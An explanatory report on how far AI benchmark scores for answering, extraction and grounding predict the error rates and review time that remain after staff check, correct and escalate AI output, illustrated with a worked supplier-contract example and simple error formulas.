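# Do AI benchmark scores predict how well people can review, correct and escalate AI output at work?

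## What a benchmark score is and what happens to AI output at work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which developers and buyers use to compare AI systems. The benchmarks relevant to office work mostly test answering (replying to questions), extraction (pulling stated facts out of documents) and grounding (keeping every claim tied to a given source). Organisations often choose AI products by these scores and then rely on staff to check the output, correct it and escalate doubtful cases. The scores measure the AI system's performance, and how much they also indicate about the staff's performance is an empirical question that evaluators have seldom studied. According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), evaluators rarely validate benchmarks against the real-world outcomes that good scores are supposed to represent.

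### From the test score to the signed table

Suppose a purchasing department has 400 supplier contracts and wants a table with a row for each contract and eight columns: supplier, start date, expiry date, notice period, renewal terms, price increases, liability caps and governing law. It buys an AI tool to fill in the table. A contracts officer checks the rows, a company lawyer resolves clauses the officer finds unclear, and the purchasing manager signs off on the table. From then on, the department uses the table instead of opening the contracts. This is a workflow, the sequence of people, tools and decisions used to produce and approve a piece of work.

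Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes four things one could measure: answers on a benchmark, outputs of the finished tool, the work after human review, and the consequences. Sound evidence about each one does not automatically justify inferring the consequences from the benchmark answers.

The department can find a benchmark very like its own task. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI systems 370 business documents, with a list of fields to fill for each type of document, and compared the systems' values with the correct ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on documents of more than fifty. The researchers' own company sells the tool that came top, so the ranking should be read with some caution. A single average would have hidden the gap between short and long documents,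 which still matters to a buyer with sixty-page contracts.

The department, however, installs an AI tool, which is a product that combines a model with instructions, document search, an interface and permissions. These additions change the output. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine one medical model inside two products. One product passes a question about a drug interaction directly to the model. The other instructs the model to collect the patient's history, medicines and allergies before answering. The advice differs even though the model and its test score are the same. In an experiment with 180 transcripts from three leading models, the same team found that instructions to help the user check an answer raised one model's rating to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged.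 So a vendor who replaces the model in a tool cannot assume that the old instructions will still work.

Some evaluators do test finished tools. The *Vals Legal AI Report* from Vals AI, an evaluation company, compared four legal products with practising lawyers in February 2025. On extraction, the products scored between 64.0% and 75.1%, and lawyers without AI scored 71.1%. Those products are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The design is still instructive because it measured the tools' output before anyone had reviewed it.

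The work after human review is the table that the manager signs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. The brief would take ninety minutes by hand. One analyst reads the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft and approves it unchecked in six minutes. By time alone the second analyst does far better, but the brief still has two wrong figures. Lijo therefore measures both the time taken and the defects left in the finished piece, and counts as a defect anything the task's owner would send back. In the contract table, a defect is any cell the manager would send back if the manager knew what the contract said.

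*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measured performance at this stage by having people check court files against a list of legal requirements, with and without an AI assistant. (A default judgment is a ruling against a party who has not answered a claim.) With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time they spent on each requirement fell by over 25%. These figures describe people and the tool working together, so the assistant's own accuracy, even if it had been published, would not have provided them.

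The last thing to consider is the consequences, such as whether the department gives notice on time or is bound for another year to a supplier it meant to drop. Two tables with the same number of defects can have very different consequences, because one wrong date may not matter for a decade and another may fall due next week. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, therefore separates how often a failure happens, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. Williams finds that existing studies of legal AI count how often particular tools fail, but don't grade how severe the failures are or measure how easy they are to detect.

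### Reviewable, correctable, escalatable

Review means that a person checks an AI output before anyone uses it. Correction means changing a faulty output until it is fit for use, or redoing the work. Escalation means passing a case from the tool, or from a first reviewer, to a person with the authority or skill to decide it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat all three as parts of human oversight, which they define as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. They say an overseer needs enough understanding to recognize when action is needed and enough control to take it. Assigning someone the role guarantees neither, so each activity needs a working test.

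An output is reviewable if a competent person can find its errors in the time available. This depends largely on whether the errors are of commission (something false is in the output) or omission (something necessary is missing). The contracts officer can catch a wrong notice period by opening the contract at the right clause. With an omission, as Williams points out for legal drafting, nothing in the output shows where to look, so the reviewer has to redo the tool's work. A table helps a little because a reviewer can notice a blank cell, but a cell that lists two of three liability caps looks complete. Similarly, a test by Vals AI asked tools to find every passage that disclaimed a warranty. The correct answer had three clauses, and each tool found at least one, but none found all three.

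Reviewers can run out of time even when every error is easy to see. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, ran an older, small language model on 102 contracts from CUAD, a benchmark in which experts have marked 41 types of clause. The model found 82.2% of the marked clauses, but it also returned 30,464 candidate passages, roughly 300 per contract, and only a fifth of them matched anything the experts had marked. Tekin did not time any reviewers, but at ten seconds a passage, a reviewer would need fifty minutes for each contract and would spend most of that time discarding passages.

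Tools can shorten the search by showing where each value came from. On part of their documents, Zhang and colleagues give a system credit for grounding only if it gives the correct value and marks the right spot on the page. Such scoring is uncommon. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks, mostly well-known tests of general assistants, and found none that scored whether an output helps the user check it.

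Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, can keep people from noticing errors they are able to find. The detection rate, the share of faulty outputs that reviewers notice, measures how they actually perform. An organisation can estimate it with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the output on purpose. If 160 of the table's 3,200 cells are wrong and the officer notices 112 of them, the detection rate is 70%. If the officer corrects all 112 and introduces no new errors, 48 wrong cells remain. The final error rate, the share of outputs still wrong after review and correction, is then 1.5%.

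An output is correctable if fixing it takes less effort than redoing the work and happens before the output causes harm. A wrong date takes seconds to retype. If the tool has confused original contracts with later amendments throughout the table, the officer may do better to start again, even if many cells are right. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of unusually difficult documents, notes that extraction mistakes need more review and correction when they surface late in a workflow. Lijo assumes that a defect takes 10 minutes to repair if a checker finds it and 600 minutes to unwind if it gets through. For a missed notice deadline, 600 minutes may be too low.

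An output is escalatable if doubtful cases reach someone with the authority to change the result in time, which here means before the manager signs. Often the tool itself has to mark which cases are doubtful, so its calibration matters. Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated tool marks cells as 90% certain, about nine in ten are correct. If a tool is equally sure of every cell, it can't single out any doubtful ones to send to the lawyer.

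Regulators have begun to ask whether a person really reviews AI output. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), studied automated recruitment at more than 30 employers and published its findings in March 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires a person to have real influence over a decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In one of the ICO's cases, a tool rated job applicants red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review them all, but concentrated on the greens and glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classed those rejections as solely automated, although the manager had clicked the button. By the same reasoning, a purchasing manager who signs off 400 rows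 after looking only at the 20 that the tool flagged has not reviewed the other 380.

The European Union's AI Act sets out these powers in more detail. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must deliver high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse that output. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, the act's list of high-risk areas. A table of supplier contracts would not normally fall under these rules, though the officer and the lawyer need much the same powers.

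### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that a benchmark predicts performance at work can mean that it ranks tools correctly, forecasts the level of an outcome, or forecasts which individual cases will go wrong. A score can do one of these without doing the others.

A buyer with five tools to choose from needs only the right order. Correlation expresses how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no consistent tendency) to 1 (perfect agreement), and rank correlation does the same with places in an order. Suppose the five tools come first to fifth on a benchmark. The department then tries all five on the same contracts with comparable reviewers and orders them by final error rate, fewest errors first. The benchmark's winner comes second, its runner-up first, and the rest come third, fifth and fourth. Spearman's formula for rank correlation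 is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a tool's two places and n is the number of tools. Here it gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. That looks impressive, but five tools would line up at least this well about one time in fifteen by luck alone.

The department has just estimated predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts a separately measured outcome. The term comes from psychology and education, where tests measure people. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies it to AI, where it means how well an evaluation score predicts performance in real deployment. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging leaderboards by how well ranks on the test correlate with ranks on cases outside it.

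Gevers and Daelemans (2026) show how such a study works in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They scored 23 older models from six families on four popular common-sense benchmarks and on reworked versions of these, then compared the models' rankings with their rankings on eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge. They also controlled for model size and general ability, since a bigger model may do better at everything. The benchmarks were most consistently helpful in predicting results on two tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about whether events are physically plausible. They were poor predictors of results on sarcasm. All eight tasks were also tests without a human reviewer, so their results are arguably easier to predict than a final error rate.

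The purchasing manager has to decide how many days of checking to pay for, and so needs to know the tools' final error rates. A rank correlation of 0.8 doesn't provide them, because it is consistent with rates between 1% and 2% and with rates between 20% and 40%. The score can also mislead because it may count something other than what the manager signs. Suppose the tool gets 95% of cells right on the department's own contracts, as it did on the test. If errors fall independently, the chance that all eight cells in a row are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so about 135 of the 400 rows contain a mistake. If the errors clustered in a few long contracts, fewer rows would contain a mistake, but the score would still be 95%.

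The officer has one afternoon for the whole table and would most like to know which rows are wrong. A benchmark score can't show this, because it is the same for every row. Reynolds makes this point about a law firm that tests a single tool on its own files, where only features that vary from request to request can explain which requests fail. For the contracts, these might be page count, scan quality, the number of amendments, or the tool's stated confidence if that is well calibrated. To find out whether the benchmark score predicts anything, the firm would have to run several tools on the same cases. Vals AI judged that only the largest law firms had the means to run such side-by-side trials.

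## What tests of answering, extraction and grounding measure

Buyers who can't run side-by-side trials rely on published scores. The scoring rule determines how much a score helps the person who will check the output. Evaluators use very different rules for answering, extraction and grounding, and each rule leaves out something a reviewer would want to know.

### Answering, and declining to answer

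AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, tests how many facts a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't recall one. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The model has no documents or web access, and each question calls for a short, exact answer such as a date or a figure. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain that the model is told to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

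A second model compares each reply with a reference answer and grades it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies with each grade, in that order, then

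accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

A model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were a fact. The hallucination rate here is unusual because its denominator includes only the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

Suppose two tools are given the same 100 questions. Tool X gets 70 right and 5 wrong, and declines to answer 25. Tool Y answers all 100, getting 75 right and 25 wrong.

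| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Net score | 65 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 17% | 100% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 7% | 25% |

Y leads on accuracy, the measure that almost all question-answering tests use, but it gives reviewers five times as many errors as X. The bottom row matters most to reviewers because it shows how much of what they receive is wrong. X leaves more work undone, but its 25 unanswered questions are easy to identify, while reviewers have to check Y's answers to find the 25 false ones.

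X has the higher net score because each error loses one point, but the size of that penalty is a choice. If each error loses k points, X scores 70 − 5k and Y scores 75 − 25k, so X is ahead whenever k is more than a quarter. The penalty also determines when a model should answer, because answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). That threshold is a half when k is 1 and about 91% when k is 10. If a wrong answer does a department ten times as much harm as a right one does good, a tool that does well under the one-point penalty may still answer far too often.

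Real models can differ as X and Y do, with similar accuracy but different rates of wrong answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,884 questions with a web search tool. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet answered 66.3% correctly and OpenAI's o4-mini 66.2%. But Claude 4 Sonnet declined 22.6% of the questions and o4-mini only 7.2%, so Claude 4 Sonnet gave about 11 wrong answers per hundred questions and o4-mini about 27. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports a similar difference between two small, older models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each matched the facts in 38.8% of their answers, but their hallucination rates were 30% and 59%, respectively.

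A model can also decline too often. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 mini declined about half the questions, and a tool that did this at work would leave the user to answer them. *KGHaluBench* suggests that a model that declines should at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

The best current models get far more right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of questions wrong. It partially answers or refuses about 9%, so when it fails to get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

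A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on that measure. Jackson and colleagues point out a similar weakness in the net score. A model that declined every question would get zero, which would have put it fourth of 36 when the benchmark came out. A buyer therefore needs at least two of these figures, and the most useful pair is probably the share of questions the tool answers and the share of those answers that are wrong.

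Even with both, the reviewer doesn't know which answers to distrust. To show that, the tool would have to give a confidence level with each answer, and someone would have to test how well those levels match its accuracy. Artificial Analysis already requires models to state their confidence in another test, HLE-Diamond, but the score it reports counts only whether the answer was right.

### Extraction, from fields to whole documents

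ExtractBench, whose scorers compare values field by field, is still the closest match to the purchasing department's extraction work. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, is less like filling in a table, but its scoring shows what a field-by-field average leaves out.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDP.pdf, with 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. The model receives a request, the text of every page, and images of the pages if it can read them. It replies in free text, so the test covers reasoning as well as extraction. Another model checks the reply against about 13 criteria per task. Artificial Analysis reports the average share of criteria that a reply meets (mean pass) and, as its headline figure, the share of replies that meet every criterion (all-pass).

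A tool can get a much higher share of fields right than of whole documents. If it gets 98% of fields right and errors are independent, the calculation used for the rows of the contract table gives a 20-field document a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of being entirely correct, so about one document in three contains a mistake. With 13 criteria and an average pass rate of 90%, the same calculation gives about a 25% chance of passing all of them. A department that wants 95% of its 20-field documents to be entirely correct needs a tool that gets about 99.7% of fields right.

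Errors are seldom independent, so 67% is only a reference point. A hundred such documents have 2,000 fields, of which 40 are wrong. If each error falls in a different document, 60 documents have no errors, but if all 40 fall in two documents that the tool misread entirely, 98 have none. The field score is 98% in both cases. In the clustered case, a reviewer who can recognise a badly read document, perhaps because it is long or poorly scanned, can find all the errors by opening two files. Scattered errors give the reviewer no similar way to narrow the search. ExtractBench scores are lower for long documents than for short ones, which suggests that real errors do cluster to some extent.

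The better figure for a buyer depends on what happens to the output next. If people plan to use whole documents without checking them, all-pass is the better guide. It is a poor guide to correction time, because a reply that misses one criterion and a reply that misses twelve both count as failures, even though the officer could fix the first in a minute and might have to redo the second. Mean pass separates the two, but it gives every criterion the same weight, so a misspelt supplier name can lower the score as much as a wrong expiry date. Neither figure distinguishes a missing value, which may show up as a gap, from a false one.

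The judging can also miss false statements, because the judging model receives the request, the reply and one criterion at a time, but never the PDF. If a reply meets all its criteria but adds a false statement that none of them covers, the judge has nothing to check it against. Artificial Analysis has fixed this problem in Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark made of whole professional tasks, where work with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it passes every criterion.

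Scores also depend on how documents are prepared before the model reads them. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI use the same tasks, but Artificial Analysis converts the PDFs to text and images itself, while Surge AI sends the raw files to each provider's own document reader. Surge AI also uses a different judge, and Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. A commercial tool will prepare documents in its own way, so neither set directly predicts how well the same model will perform inside that tool.

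### Grounding

FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can write at length without going beyond a given document. The model receives the document, a request and an instruction to use only that document. One request is for a summary of the complications that researchers found in a study of older mothers. The longest documents run to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or roughly 24,000 English words.

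Google DeepMind (2024) describes two scoring steps for the original version. AI judges first disqualify responses that do not properly address the request. They then decide whether the document supports each of the remaining responses. The final score averages the verdicts of three judging models over 1,719 examples. The second version keeps the same requests and documents but uses newer judges.

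In December 2025 Cheng and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score, 74.2%. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since then, so the best score at the end of 2026 is probably higher.

A score of 76% doesn't show a reviewer why the other 24% of responses failed. Some may have been evasive, which wastes the reviewer's time, and others may have contained unsupported claims, which the reviewer could miss. The score also doesn't show how many claims in a failed response were unsupported, or where they were.

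A perfectly grounded summary can still mislead a purchasing manager if the contract it summarizes has been superseded. The people who wrote the requests were also told to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, but much office work needs all three. To work out the last day for giving notice, a tool has to find the right clause and then calculate the date, and a good grounding score is evidence only about the first step.

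The judges make mistakes too. For the image questions in the same suite, Cheng and colleagues compared the AI judge with human annotators. It caught 78% of the contradictions that people had marked, and people agreed with 63% of those it reported. The grounding judges have a different task and may do better or worse, but a two-point gap between models is still weak evidence that one is better.

A rough comparison of the 15 models that took both the suite's web-search and grounding tests shows practically no relation between their rankings on the two. The Spearman correlation is about 0.04. OpenAI's o3, for example, came fourth on search and fourteenth on grounding. Two Gemini 2.5 models, which did very well on grounding and badly on search, account for more than half of the disagreement, so a different set of models might give a higher correlation. Among these 15, though, a buyer who chose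 a summarising tool by its question-answering score would have done little better than choosing at random.

### What makes a citation useful

Many tools attach citations to their output. These citations make review easier only if they refer to real sources, the sources support the claims, and the reader can confirm this quickly.

The contract table might give a notice period of 90 days and cite clause 14.2 of the master agreement. The citation exists if the agreement has a clause 14.2. It supports the claim only if that clause sets a notice period of 90 days and no later amendment has changed it. If the tool cites only "the master agreement", with no clause number, the citation may be correct, but the officer has to search sixty pages to check it.

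Some tests don't check whether a cited source exists, although this is easy to check. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, the judging model sees the finished work but not the source files. Artificial Analysis therefore tells it to judge citations on whether they are present, specific and well formed, so a made-up citation in the right format could pass.

FACTS Grounding tests whether the source supports an answer, but the model doesn't have to point to any passage. ExtractBench comes closest to what a reviewer needs because it sometimes gives credit for showing where a value came from, but even there nobody measured how long a reader takes to check it. If the officer needs ten seconds to confirm each of the table's 3,200 cells, the whole job takes about nine hours. At two minutes a cell, it takes about 107 hours.

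Legal research shows how easily people assume that a claim is supported because the source it cites is real. Some AI legal research tools search for sources before they answer, and Reynolds recounts that vendors advertised them as free of hallucinations because of how they were built. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested such tools in a preregistered study and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Searching first makes a cited case more likely to exist, but the search can return the wrong case, and the model can misstate the right one.

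The 17% figure is dated, because it describes products from 2025 or earlier and models have improved a great deal since. Newer legal tests such as Harvey LAB-AA check for hallucinations in work that models produce under the evaluator's own set-up, so they don't provide an updated rate for commercial research products. The vendors' inference from their products' design would be just as weak today, because the design is a reason to expect fewer errors but can't show how many remain.

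### The Oxford audit

The audit in which Vishwarupe and colleagues found no benchmark that scores help with checking dates from May 2026. The team, based at Oxford, chose 16 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two replies, and τ-bench, where a model serves simulated customers under a company's rules. Two coders from outside the team gave each benchmark a score of 0, 1 or 2 on eight dimensions:

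- clarifying a vague request
- letting the user steer how the model reaches its answer
- helping the user verify the result
- keeping track of earlier turns in a conversation
- building a shared understanding with the user
- measuring who does the work of repairing misunderstandings
- adapting to the individual user
- reflecting a real workflow, with its policies and oversight

A benchmark scored 2 only if it explicitly measured the property. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores and settled the rest by discussion, usually choosing the lower score.

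The coders disagreed about only one of the zeros for helping the user verify the result. One coder gave HELM, a broad suite of tests from Stanford, a point for its measures of explanation. The other objected that those measures serve researchers, not users, and the score stayed at zero. Only τ-bench scored above zero for letting the user steer, with one point. τ-bench and Common Ground, a test built on a collaborative puzzle, had the highest total, 8 out of 16.

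WildBench takes its tasks from over a million real conversations with chatbots, but it still scored 0 on six of the eight dimensions because its graders apply a checklist to a single response. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues noted the same habit in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, their 2025 review of about 110 critical studies. One recurring complaint was that evaluators test a model once, in isolation, and ignore how people interact with it.

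An important gap in the audit is that its 16 benchmarks leave out FACTS Grounding and include no citation test, no document extraction test and no fact test that scores abstention. The team's definitions mention citations and signs of uncertainty as ways to help a user check, so ExtractBench might well have earned a point for giving credit when a model marks the right spot on the page. AA-Omniscience is harder to call, because declining to answer signals uncertainty but doesn't help anyone check the answers the model does give. The finding of no credit anywhere therefore holds for the best-known general benchmarks, but we don't yet know how the tests closest to office work would score.

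In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) sorted the 100 most common tasks, which made up just over half of all use, in a record of over four million requests to Claude. Requests for the AI to review the user's own work, the reverse of people reviewing AI output, figured in 58.9% of the use they analysed. As of May 2025, no major benchmark tested this kind of review or the structuring of data, according to the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?*. Extraction tests have since begun to cover data structuring.

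### Model, tool and setting

Vishwarupe and colleagues explain why a buyer can't learn how a tool behaves from better model scores alone. They write behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is everything the tool adds (instructions, memory, search, interface) and C is the setting (the users, the type of task and the oversight arrangements). A benchmark that tests M with fixed instructions can't distinguish the two medical products that share a model, because they differ only in S.

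A buyer could test models separately and then add a standard allowance for good instructions only if instructions had about the same effect on every model. The team tested this by giving three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout) 15 medical, legal and technical requests, each under four sets of instructions, for a total of 180 transcripts. One set was plain. The other three told the model to ask clarifying questions before answering, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer.

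Two raters who didn't know which instructions the model had been given scored how much each transcript helped the user verify the answer, again from 0 to 2. On requests that left out important details, the checking instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, with all 12 transcripts getting the maximum score. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under every set of instructions. Llama 4 Scout averaged 1.25 with plain instructions and 0.50 with the checking instructions, but with so few transcripts the drop could be due to chance.

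Three of the 15 requests already contained all the details the model needed. Averaged over the four sets of instructions, Claude's rating for verification help was almost the same on these as on the vague ones (0.75 against 0.79). The model seems to have offered caveats whether or not the request needed them. If every answer comes with a warning, a reviewer can't use the warnings to decide where to look.

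These results are good evidence that the effect of instructions depends on the model, so the same allowance for instructions can't be applied to every model. They are weaker evidence about review itself, because the raters judged the text of the replies and nobody used the suggested checks to find an error. A reply could get full marks for stating a confidence level even if that level was badly calibrated. The experiment varied only the model and the instructions, so the claim that the setting matters is supported by argument, not by these data.

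The team accepts that model tests are cheap, repeatable and easy to compare between laboratories, and it doesn't propose dropping them. It recommends that anyone making a claim about a system report which model, instructions and setting they tested, and write "not measured" where they have no measurement. A buyer can ask a vendor for the same information.

The team goes too far, though, in treating evidence about the model as an upper bound on what one can claim for the system around it. A system can be more accurate than its model alone. A model with document search can answer questions it would get wrong from memory, and a competent reviewer can correct a mediocre draft.

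## How human review turns a tool's errors into final errors

A test score describes a tool's output before anyone has checked it. To work out how many errors will be in the table that the manager signs, the department also needs to know what the reviewer does with the tool's output, right and wrong. A simple model needs four quantities:

- e, the tool's error rate (the share of its outputs that are wrong)
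- d, the detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices)
- g, the chance that the reviewer properly fixes an error after noticing it
- f, the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct output

### The final error rate

If the tool makes an error and the reviewer misses it, the output stays wrong. This happens in a share e(1 − d) of all outputs. In a further share, e·d(1 − g), the reviewer notices the error but doesn't fix it properly. Finally, the tool may be right and the reviewer may change the output to something wrong, which adds (1 − e)f. These cases don't overlap, so

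final error rate = e(1 − d) + e·d(1 − g) + (1 − e)f.

The earlier calculation for the contract table assumed that the officer fixed every error they found (g = 1) and introduced none (f = 0). Under those assumptions, the formula reduces to e(1 − d).

In practice g may be well below 1. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who redoes the task after noticing an error, so g is the worker's own success rate. In the paper's numerical example g is 75%, so a worker who noticed every error would still leave a quarter uncorrected. A failed fix can also do more harm than a missed error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags mistakes in US food-aid cases and staff correct them, while ordinary reviewers check the unflagged cases. In the simulation, 25 jurisdictions reached the target when the AI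 flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, and 24 did when it flagged 80% but staff fixed only 60% of the real errors among the flagged cases. An ordinary reviewer may still find an error that the AI missed, but nobody rechecks a flagged case after a failed fix.

The chance of spoiling a correct output matters more as tools improve. Review lowers the error rate only if e·d·g is greater than (1 − e)f. Suppose a tool errs in 1% of outputs, and the reviewer catches half the errors, fixes 90% of those, and spoils 1% of the correct outputs. Review then removes 0.45 percentage points of error and adds 0.99, so the final error rate is 1.54%, compared with 1% without review. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of this kind in data from an experiment where people answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's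 answer and could change their own. GPT-4o, now an old model, was right 88.4% of the time by itself, while the people who saw its answers were right 85.1% of the time. They lost more accuracy by rejecting its correct answers than they gained by rejecting its wrong ones.

### Choosing between two tools

Suppose the department is choosing between two tools, and the officer correctly fixes every error they catch and adds no new ones. Tool A gets 10% of rows wrong, and the officer catches 80% of its errors. In 1,000 rows it makes 100 errors, of which 20 remain after review, so the final error rate is 2%. Tool B gets 5% of rows wrong, but the officer catches half of its errors. It makes 50 errors, of which 25 remain, so the final error rate is 2.5%. Tool B would score higher on a benchmark that closely matched the department's work, but Tool A's table would have fewer errors after review.

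B is the better choice when 0.05(1 − d) is less than 0.02, that is, when the officer catches more than 60% of its errors. B makes half as many errors as A, so the officer can miss up to twice the share of them (40% instead of 20%) before B loses its advantage.

The comparison also depends on g and f. If the officer fixes 90% of the errors found and spoils 1% of the correct rows, both tools have a final error rate of exactly 3.7%. If the officer fixes only 80%, B has the lower final error rate, at just under 4% against 4.5% for A, because the officer has more of A's errors to correct.

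### When accuracy saves time

Let r be the time it takes to read an output and check it against the source, k the time it takes to fix an error, and H the time the work takes without the tool. The expected time per output is

r + e·d·k,

and the tool saves time if this is less than H. Lijo also counts the time spent writing instructions and waiting for the draft. The formula leaves out g because a failed fix takes time too. Errors that the reviewer misses add nothing to the total, so a careless reviewer looks efficient.

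Suppose a row takes 30 minutes to fill in by hand, 20 minutes to check and 10 minutes to fix. The expected time per row is 20 + 0.10 × 0.80 × 10 = 20.8 minutes with tool A, 20.25 minutes with tool B and 20 minutes with a perfect tool. The perfect tool would save less than a minute per row compared with A, because the officer can't tell that a row is right without checking it. If the officer has to read the whole contract to make sure that no liability cap is missing, checking may take the full 30 minutes, and even a perfect tool would save no time as long as the department requires full review.

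Lijo calculates a similar limit from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. An expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, so a workflow that reviews every draft can be at most 3.7 times as fast as the expert alone, even if drafts are instant and perfect. With GPT-5, a 2025 model, the workflow was only 1.12 times as fast if experts redid from scratch every draft that graders had not rated better than an expert's own work. Newer models can get closer to 3.7, but only faster review can raise the limit. The 109 minutes is the time graders took to judge the drafts, and review at work may take more or less.

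Better displays can shorten r without raising d. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. People can also save time by reviewing fewer outputs, but a tool's accuracy is a poor guide to how many they can skip. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems differed by 0.3 points in accuracy, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. The choice of cases to hand over depends on a cost rule, which a later section covers.

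The faster tool may leave more errors. B saves 0.55 minutes per row compared with A but leaves five more errors per 1,000 rows, so it saves 110 minutes for each extra error. If an error that gets through takes more than 110 minutes to fix later, A is the better choice. Lijo calls this threshold the break-even defect cost and calculates it for an experiment in which consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 37.7 minutes and 84.5% for those without AI. Using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

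### What the benchmark contributes

A benchmark of tool output can at most estimate e. It has no reviewer, so it can't show how many errors a reviewer would notice, fix or add, or how long the checking would take. The estimate is useful only if the benchmark's tasks resemble the organisation's own. The model that did much worse on ExtractBench's long documents than on its short ones, for example, has no single error rate to put into the formula. The benchmark must also count errors in the same unit as the organisation, because an error rate for cells usually understates the error rate for whole rows.

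Combining e from a benchmark with d from a study of reviewers can give the wrong final error rate, as an example from Reynolds shows. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. Multiplying the 10% error rate by the 1% miss rate gives an estimate of one faulty memo in a thousand. But if the tool fails to find a controlling case on 20% of requests, and nobody searches for it separately, a fifth of the memos are faulty even though both original findings are correct.

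The calculation can still fail when both studies cover the same tools and requests. Reynolds shows that it is justified if, once we know what is wrong with a draft, knowing the tool's benchmark score does not help predict whether the reviewer will catch it. This condition may not hold if the mistakes high-scoring tools make are more fluent, and reviewers are therefore more likely to trust them.

### Why the detection rate changes with the tool

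The detection rate is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose the officer catches 95% of false entries and 20% of omissions, whichever tool made them, and that the two tools make these errors:

| Per 1,000 rows | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| False entries | 80 | 20 |
| False entries the officer misses | 4 | 1 |
| Omissions | 20 | 30 |
| Omissions the officer misses | 16 | 24 |
| Overall detection rate | 80% | 50% |

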